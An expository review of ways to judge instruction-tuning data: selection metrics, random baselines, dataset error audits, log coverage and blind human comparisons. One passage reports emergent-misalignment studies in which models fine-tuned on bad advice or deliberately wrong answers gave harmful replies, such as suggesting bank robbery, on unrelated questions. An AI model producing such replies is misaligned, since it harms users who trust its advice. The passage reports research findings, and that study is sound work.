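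Validation perplexity may favour long answers too. If it averages over all answer tokens, as is usual, a 200-token answer counts as much as 200 one-word answers, and training on longer answers helps a model predict the tokens in long answers. Each run also used a single random seed. Response ratio had an advantage with both models and both collections, so that advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, though some of the smaller differences between bins may be.

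### Long answers help in maths but not in code

*OpenDataArena* compared metrics across whole datasets instead of within one. It computed the rank correlation between each metric and the scores of the models trained on the data. The strongest positive correlation was 0.81, between average response length and maths scores. The correlation between response length and scores over all domains was 0.40. Higher ratings of the whole example, such as whether the answer is correct and complete, also tended to go with better scores, while ratings of the question alone had little or no positive correlation with them.

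For code, the correlation between response length and scores was −0.29, which is weak but opposite in sign to the correlation for maths. Another metric, the predicted probability that a question needs several steps of reasoning, had a correlation of 0.54 with code scores and −0.69 with maths scores. *OpenDataArena* suggests that short, efficient programs make better examples than wordy ones. Whatever the reason, a team that applied the maths rule "longer is better" to code would probably choose worse data.

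The maths figure also needs some caution because the project used different training settings for datasets of long worked reasoning, so response length partly predicts which settings a dataset received. Long responses also often come from recent reasoning models, whose solutions may be better for reasons other than length. The DeGMatch experiments offer some support for length within a single pool, but the longest maths solutions there also contained more than twice as much text as random ones.

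### Eighteen metrics in six subjects

The quality track of DataPrep-Bench is the broadest of these tests. Liang and colleagues correlated 18 metrics with benchmark scores for pools of public instruction datasets in six subjects, using Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral as base models. They left out LESS because its gradients would have taken too much compute and it needs a known target task.

The pools contain few datasets, so chance alone can produce quite strong correlations. A correlation is usually called significant if unrelated quantities would show one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The table gives the correlation that a single model's results need to reach to be significant, and the size of the alignment score's correlation averaged over the three models.

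| Subject | Datasets in the pool | Datasets on the subject | Correlation needed | Alignment score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 14 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Maths | 10 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Science | 9 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Medicine | 8 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Finance | 8 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Law | 8 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The alignment score is the only metric whose correlation exceeds 0.70 in all three of maths, science and medicine. Eight of its nine correlations with individual models in those subjects are significant, the exception being science with Qwen (0.53). Other metrics do well in some subjects and badly in others. A rating of how much expertise a text requires matches the alignment score's correlation in science, and Superfiltering, which is based on prediction losses, is the best metric in finance at 0.67 but almost useless in maths and science.

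A significant correlation can still be very imprecise. For Qwen in medicine, the alignment score's correlation of 0.73 is based on eight datasets, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.95. Testing eighteen metrics on six subjects and three models also gives 324 correlations. If every metric were worthless, about 16 of these correlations would still be significant, half with the wrong sign. Picking the best metric for each subject afterwards makes it even easier to mistake luck for a real effect, just as picking the best of fifty equal datasets does. But luck can't explain the alignment score's correlations in maths, which are 0.93 with Llama and 0.94 with Mistral.

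The make-up of the pools might explain the high correlations. Only three of the ten datasets in the maths pool are about maths. Suppose those three lead to benchmark scores of 60, 62 and 64, and a metric rates them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in exactly the wrong order. If the seven general datasets all lead to a score of 40 and get a rating of 0.3, the correlation is still 0.96. Simply labelling each dataset "maths" or "not maths" would give a correlation above 0.99. Anyone choosing a maths dataset already knows which ones are about maths and wants to know which of those is best, but in this example the worst of the three has the highest rating.

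Liang and colleagues mixed the pools on purpose. If all the datasets suited the subject, their scores would lie close together and the correlations would be unstable, while a pool with nothing on the subject would be too easy for a metric that only detects irrelevant data. This is reasonable, but it gives the alignment score an advantage over metrics such as length or diversity, which don't depend on the subject. None of the 17 other metrics is a simple topic label, so the experiment can't show how much more the distance tells us than the subject alone would.

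The weak results in finance and law remain puzzling. Liang and colleagues point out that each of these pools has only one dataset on its subject, but so does the pool for medicine, where the score did well. Their other suggestion, that general embeddings represent professional conventions poorly, may be a better explanation. In finance, the correlations with the three models have sizes of 0.18, 0.57 and 0.14. The correlations average only 0.18, so they can't all have the same sign, and at least one must have the wrong sign.

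### How the maths reference dataset was made

The reference dataset for maths is ODA-Math-460k, built by Gao and colleagues at the Shanghai laboratory that runs *OpenDataArena*. They chose 25 maths datasets because models trained on them scored well on the *OpenDataArena* leaderboard, and collected 11.4 million questions from them. Removing duplicates and overlaps with benchmark questions left 4.3 million. They then dropped multiple-choice questions and any that weren't about maths, made no sense or had answers that were hard to check.

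Next they selected by difficulty, keeping a question only if Qwen3-8B failed it all four times and the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B solved it at least once in five attempts. This left about 460,000 questions, or 4% of the original collection. Another model wrote new solutions, and a verifier kept those that agreed with the reference answers.

The judgement is therefore still circular, though indirectly. The questions in the reference dataset came from datasets chosen by their scores on maths benchmarks. The metric then uses distance from that reference to predict scores on maths benchmarks, some of which are the same. *OpenDataArena* uses four of the seven maths tests in DataPrep-Bench for its leaderboard: GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME 2024. Liang and colleagues kept the test questions out of their metric, but the reference dataset still carries information about which data suits those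 tests.

It is unknown how much this raised the correlation, but there are reasons to think the effect is modest. The leaderboard only loosely guided the choice of sources. For example, OpenMathInstruct-2 supplied 14% of the final questions, even though training on it raised Qwen2.5's average score only from 26.2 to 26.8. The difficulty filter then removed most of what the leaderboard had favoured. Almost any collection of maths problems might also have produced a high correlation, because seven of the ten datasets in the pool aren't about maths.

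The overlap between the reference dataset and the candidates is a more concrete problem. Two of the three maths datasets in the pool, ScaleQuest and OpenR1-Math, supplied 19% and 2% of the reference dataset's questions. Although the solutions are new, reusing questions goes against the spirit of the rule that reference and candidates should share no examples. ScaleQuest may be close to the reference partly because they share questions. Liang and colleagues could test both problems by repeating the maths experiment with a reference dataset that doesn't draw on a leaderboard or the candidates, such as exercises from textbooks.

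The evaluation of ODA-Math-460k is also circular. Gao and colleagues report that it gives the highest maths average of the datasets they compared, 64.1 with Qwen2.5 and 68.8 with Qwen3. These averages use the same nine maths benchmarks as the leaderboard used to choose the dataset's sources. The researchers call the procedure a closed loop and mean this as a recommendation. The new solutions and the difficulty filter may well have improved the data, but a test on other benchmarks would be better evidence.

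### Random selection as a rival

A metric for selecting examples has to beat random selection, which requires no scoring. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five scores that favour difficult examples, using three datasets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of each dataset and compared the results with those from random subsets. Random selection was consistently competitive and often best. The most successful difficulty score measures how much an example's gradients vary during training.

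Four of the five scores require training a model on the full dataset, which defeats much of the purpose of selecting a subset. The study didn't include judge ratings or IFD, but it did include a score closely related to IFD that compares two trained models, one given the inputs and one not.

Pandia and colleagues think random selection does well because it covers the whole range of the data, while difficult examples come from only part of it. To measure coverage, they grouped the examples into clusters by their embeddings and compared each subset's spread over the clusters with that of the full data. Random subsets always matched the full data best. Across methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between a subset's mismatch with the full data and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90. Some of this correlation comes from subset size, since a subset with 75% of the data both resembles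 the whole more closely and trains a better model than one with 1%.

They then built a selection method from the idea. It divides the data into as many clusters as the number of examples wanted and picks one example at random from each. On the three question datasets, this did about as well as random selection. They expected a larger benefit on Tülu 3, which mixes instruction data from many domains. They trained OLMo 2 on subsets of five sizes, drawn from 50,000 Tülu 3 examples, and scored it on MMLU, the reasoning test BBH and the coding test HumanEval. The coverage method beat random selection in 11 of the 15 comparisons and was the best of all six methods in 10. Random selection beat all four difficulty scores in 7 of the 15.

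These results are noisier than the paper's summary suggests. On HumanEval, random selection scored 36.5 with 5% of the data, 31.1 with 10% and 36.4 with 15%. Adding data shouldn't lower the score by five points and then restore it, so differences of a few points on this test mean little. Noise is less likely to explain the poor results of selecting by difficulty, where the gaps were much larger. With 1% of the data, choosing the examples with the highest perplexity scored 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, compared with 47.4 and 30.8 for random selection.

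Earlier work on larger pools gave similar results. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) used two collections of around a million examples each to test methods in which a model scores its own training data. Nearly all of these methods struggled to beat random selection clearly, and selecting by length was more dependable. Ivison and colleagues found that many methods did worse than random selection, although their own RDS+ beat it on its target benchmarks. Metrics can still be useful. If half a pool consists of broken or irrelevant examples, removing them will very probably help, whereas a random sample would keep about the same proportion of them. Once a pool is reasonably clean, a metric adds much less, and it may do harm by narrowing the selection.

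### What a metric adds to its benchmark

Liang and colleagues state that their metric predicts training utility, so they don't commit circular validation. But it would be circular to use a high alignment score as evidence that a new dataset is good in ways the benchmarks don't measure. Even a metric that predicted Q(D) perfectly would only give the same value with less computation, and would miss whatever Q(D) misses.

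An imperfect metric can be much worse as a guide to what users need. Let a be the correlation between the metric and the benchmark, and b the correlation between the benchmark and real usefulness. The correlation between the metric and usefulness can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If a and b are both 0.7, the correlation between the metric and usefulness can be as low as −0.02, so the metric may be unrelated to usefulness even though each link looks fairly strong. If both are 0.9, the correlation is at least 0.62. When the errors in the two links are unrelated, the correlation is ab, or 0.49 in the first case. But the errors could easily be related. If a reference dataset and a benchmark both consist of exam questions, a candidate dataset full of exam questions will do well on both, whether or not it helps someone who wants to write a letter.

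People can trust a metric beyond its original benchmarks if it predicts results that did not influence its design. To test this, a team could keep the metric and its reference dataset unchanged, collect new datasets that are all on the subject, train models on them and score the models on new tasks from users. The metric would have to predict those scores better than both response length and chance. If it did, it would be tracking something that the original benchmarks and the new tasks have in common, which is much closer to what people mean by quality.

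Even then, the correlation would come from datasets whose makers had not tried to raise the metric. Suppose a team learns that response ratio predicts good results and has a model pad every 50-token answer to 150 tokens by restating the question and adding a polite summary. The ratio triples, which predicts a better dataset, but the answers contain nothing new to learn.

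## Checking the answers and asking people

Anyone who read a few of the padded answers would see that the extra text was useless, whatever the response ratio predicted. A team can also judge instruction data without a benchmark score by checking its answers, comparing it with what people really ask for, and letting users try the trained model. These methods usually take more work than automatic scores, and they fail in different ways.

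### What a correctness check can confirm

A program can pass its tests and still give the wrong output for inputs they don't include. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), an average of 6.67% of the wrong solutions to a sample of programming problems passed the original tests. Extra tests cut this to 1.64%, but on 134 of 257 problems, some supposedly correct solutions failed them. Some of those solutions had probably been wrong all along, while others may have given a valid output that differed from the expected one.

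In mathematics, a program usually compares the final answer with an answer key, and it can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 answers that an earlier study had labelled wrong and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases the program hadn't recognised the same answer in a different form.

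*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the opposite mistake. A student must choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, including English and at least one maths course. There are three ways to take both maths courses, three to take only algebra and three to take only geometry, which makes nine. A model counted the three ways with both maths courses three times, and also got nine. Chandra and colleagues read ten correctly answered solutions from each of two models, and found fundamentally flawed reasoning in four from one model and two from the other.

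Factual prose has no answer key. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split answers into single claims and judge whether Wikipedia passages supported each one. This works for well-documented facts, but a claim missing from Wikipedia may still be true.

### Error rates in instruction datasets

Published error rates vary widely, partly because auditors count different things. In *Quality Matters* (2024), Iskander, Cohen and colleagues audited ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, two datasets that teach models to use software tools. ChatGPT applied six criteria, such as whether the available tools could fulfil the request. Zhu and Kang hand-corrected examples from the training set of BIRD, where the task is to turn a question into a database query. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a large Qwen model checked each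 problem four times in part of the maths dataset OpenMathReasoning. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), an LLM judge compared synthetic answers for an advice model with outside sources.

| Dataset | Examples checked | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 125,000 | 84.0% |
| BIRD training set | 600 | 62.0% |
| ToolAlpaca | 4,200 | 44.8% |
| Synthetic advice | 40 | 27.5% |
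| OpenMathReasoning | 38,272 | 11.7% |

A ToolBench example counts as faulty if it fails any of the six criteria, even if its only fault is an unnecessary step. In OpenMathReasoning, 0.4% of the problems had a wrong or missing answer, and most of the rest were unsuitable in form. The 0.4% may be too low, since a model that can't solve a hard problem may not detect a wrong answer to it.

Iskander and colleagues compared ChatGPT's verdicts with their own on 50 examples from each dataset. In ToolBench, 89% of the examples ChatGPT flagged were faulty, and it flagged 95% of the faulty ones. Multiplying the share it flagged, 84.0%, by 0.89 and dividing by 0.95 gives a corrected error rate of about 79%. The same calculation gives about 37% for ToolAlpaca, though 50 examples allow only a rough correction.

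They then trained a model on 10,000 ToolBench examples that met all six criteria. It handled 52% of the test requests adequately, compared with 35% for a model trained on 10,000 random examples and 45% for one trained on 73,000 unfiltered ones. On the smaller ToolAlpaca, the differences were within the margin of error. The test probably favoured the filtered data somewhat, because the researchers had used three of the same criteria to clean the test requests, whereas real users sometimes ask for vague or impossible things.

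Zhu and Kang's experiment is cleaner in this respect because they corrected the faulty BIRD examples instead of dropping them, so the questions stayed the same. Five models trained on the corrected version were between 5.7% and 12.1% more accurate than the same models trained on the original. The test questions also came from a corrected version. This matters because BIRD's own evaluation questions are unreliable, and a model can lose points on them for writing the right query. *SALUS* (2026) found errors in 68 of 200 randomly chosen evaluation questions, and 47 of those errors remained after BIRD's makers revised the set.

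### Wrong answers that raise the score

Removing wrong answers doesn't reliably raise benchmark scores. In *OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 151,251 programming solutions that passed their tests scored 47.0 on LiveCodeBench, while one trained on the same number of failing solutions scored 52.3. But the failing solutions belonged to harder problems, which may explain the higher score. Filtering by correctness tends to discard hard or unusual problems, which is why it was only marginally better than random selection in *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025).

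Yu and colleagues got good results with wrong maths solutions, which left open whether complete nonsense would work too. Chandra and colleagues tested this by training a small Gemma model on different solutions to problems from MATH. The table shows each run's best accuracy on 500 test problems.

| Solutions used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by people | 17% |
| Written by a larger model, right final answer | 23% |
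| Written by a larger model, wrong final answer | 19% |
| Half with right answers, half deliberately nonsensical | 14% |
| All deliberately nonsensical | 8% |

The model scored 12% without training, so training on the nonsense lowered its accuracy, while training on ordinary wrong solutions raised it. The ordinary wrong solutions contain sound steps, and their style is also easier for the model to predict than human prose. When the larger model rephrased the human solutions without adding anything, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%.

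Correctness matters more when every step has to be right. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the same Gemma model scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

Correct answers also matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model sees no worked solution and the rewards depend on the answer key. Earlier researchers had reported that wrong keys worked almost as well as right ones. Zhu and Kang removed the answers in the supposedly wrong keys that were actually right, about 16% of the total. Accuracy on MATH-500 was then 9% lower than with correct keys, and no better than when the model was rewarded merely for putting its answer in the expected place. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that even random rewards raised the score of a Qwen maths model but did little for Llama or harmed it, and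 attributes the difference to leaked test questions in Qwen's pretraining data.

Training data can also damage a model in ways that a good benchmark score doesn't reveal. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow subject produces harmful replies on unrelated ones. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice.

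Even harmless false answers can make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. After training on slightly wrong maths answers, 4% of its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, rising to over 60% with the most wrong answers. Its MMLU score barely changed. In a related experiment with single false facts, a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, because the text contained nothing harmful.

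The effect was larger when the model disbelieved the answers more strongly. Honest mistakes that seem plausible to a model may therefore do less harm than deliberate falsehoods, which would fit the good results of Yu and colleagues. But they tested only reasoning, so they could have missed changes in how their models answered other questions.

Even a true answer may teach a model to state things it can't know, if the answer contains facts that the base model doesn't know. Becker and colleagues asked the base model five questions about each factual claim in their training data and removed the claims it couldn't recall consistently. Training on the remaining claims raised the share of supported claims in the model's biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model refused to write about 252 of 500 people, up from four, and made only half as many supported claims in total. Whether that is an improvement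 depends on how much harm a false claim would do.

### What a sample and its reviewers can prove

Nobody can read 50,000 examples carefully, so teams usually review a random sample. If 200 examples contain 10 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7% to 9%. In a dataset of 50,000, that means 1,350 to 4,500 faulty examples. The interval's width depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset size. Halving the width takes about four times as many examples. For the 40 advice answers, 11 of which were wrong, the interval is 16% to 43%.

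Data can contain errors even if reviewers find none in a sample. If they find none in n examples, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, or 3% for a sample of 100. An error that affects one example in a thousand has only an 18% chance of turning up in a sample of 200.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 80%, the ten errors they found suggest a true rate of about 6%. One check is to have two people review the same examples and calculate Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

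κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the share of examples on which they agree and E is the share expected by chance. Suppose each reviewer calls 90% of the examples correct, and they agree on 90%. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, by chance, so κ is only 0.44.

Iskander and colleagues wrote guidelines for each criterion, rated the same 20 examples and discussed their differences before dividing up the rest. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.67 on whether a request contained enough detail, 0.51 on whether its parts belonged together and 0.41 on whether the tools could fulfil it. These reviewers had written the criteria themselves, so people hired for the job might well agree less.

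Careful review is slow. For *QUEST* (2026), ten people inspected 100 training tasks for research agents, some of which took more than an hour. They had first practised on shared examples until they agreed more than 95% of the time. High agreement is weak evidence of reliable review when most examples pass, because two reviewers who each pass 97% of examples would agree on 94% by chance.

Lay reviewers can judge whether an answer is clear and polite and follows the instruction. But many would accept the flawed solution about the courses because its total is right. Experts' time is best spent on answers like that, where a layperson wouldn't notice the error.

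### Comparing the data with real requests

A dataset can be free of errors and still teach little that users need. To check its coverage, a team can take each request in a log of real conversations and use an embedding model to find the closest instruction in the dataset. Requests with no close match reveal gaps. For example, the team can learn before training that the dataset has plenty of algebra but nothing like a request for help with an awkward email to a landlord.

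After training, the team can measure how well the model predicts real conversations that played no part in choosing the data. The loss on the replies is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ)

where t₁ to t_N are the tokens of the replies. There are no lettered options, and no program has to extract an answer, so a dataset gains nothing by teaching those formats. But the result depends on who wrote the replies. In WildChat, the best-known public collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them. A model trained on answers from GPT-4 would predict these replies well, including the ones that are wrong. The team could ask experts to correct the replies, at the cost of reviewing every conversation it uses.

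The requests are biased too. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), people contributed to WildChat in return for free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site used mainly by developers and researchers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft's Copilot conversations.

Suppose ten people send 50 requests each, all for fiction, and 500 others send one each, 50 of them for fiction. Fiction makes up 55% of the requests, but only 12% of the people asked for it. A team that matched its data to the requests would weight it heavily toward what those ten people want. The team should decide whether to count requests or people, and should keep each person's conversations together, either in the selection set or in the test set.

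Logs also differ by product and go out of date. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that WildChat prompts are on average about ten times as long as those that people typed into models with web search. The first WildChat release, with about a million conversations, ends in May 2024, and many people now use models for work that the models of that time couldn't do. A company's own recent logs are usually a better guide, if its users have agreed to this. For chatbots that teachers built for their courses, *EduWild* (2026) pairs each conversation with the teacher's instructions, so reviewers can judge a reply by what the teacher wanted.

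### Letting people judge the trained model

In a blind comparison, people see two answers to the same request without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one. To judge data, a team trains copies of one base model on different datasets and shows people their answers in random order. If one copy wins 165 of 300 comparisons, or 55%, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 61%, so the two may be equally good. With the same win rate over 1,000 comparisons, the interval would be 52% to 58%. People, like LLM judges, can prefer an answer for its length or confident tone, and they may miss factual errors.

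Users of Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, bring their own requests, which makes it hard to prepare for particular questions, but companies have found other ways to gain an advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would still be about two standard errors too high on average. Google and OpenAI also received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the site. Training on even a limited amount of such data raised scores on Arena Hard, which uses the same kind of requests, by up to 112%.

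Outsiders could also manipulate the votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes. A cheat can recognise a model by a hidden pattern in its text or with a trained classifier, and then vote for it, but any one model appears in only about 1% of new comparisons. Voting against its rivals in other comparisons works much better, because every result can affect the whole ranking. In the simulations, a few hundred false votes were enough to move a model up.

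A public ranking is also less useful for judging training data because its models differ in many other ways. A private trial is harder to rig and can measure what users are trying to achieve. A company could randomly assign staff to one of two models trained on different datasets, then record how long they take to finish a letter and how much of the model's draft they rewrite.

Such trials can protect participants from errors. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in British schools checked each message from an AI tutor, LearnLM, before a pupil saw it. They found factual or language errors in five of 3,617 drafts. In one, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. The count leaves out any errors the tutors missed. The trial didn't compare training datasets, but the same arrangement would work for a team that wanted to.

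### Which checks to combine

For a narrow task such as sorting insurance claims, correctness and coverage are fairly easy to check. Staff can verify the labels on a few hundred training examples and compare the dataset with recent claims. A short trial on new claims, with staff checking each decision, will show whether the model saves them work. Public conversation logs and voting leaderboards are of little use here.

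A general assistant needs much broader evidence. The team should first check that the data covers what people ask for, preferably against several logs with different kinds of users, because no reviewer can guess every request. The team can then review a separate sample for each common type of request, since the error rate could be 5% overall but 40% in tax advice. Blind comparisons should use new requests from people outside the team, and experts should check the facts in the winning answers.

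A small sample is not enough where errors are dangerous, as in advice about medicines. To show that fewer than one example in a thousand is wrong, the team would have to check about 3,000 examples and find no errors, so for a small dataset it may be simpler to have experts check every answer. The team should also test whether the trained model indicates when it lacks the information to answer, and whether its replies on unrelated subjects have become harmful. At the start of a trial, a qualified person should approve every message before a patient sees it.
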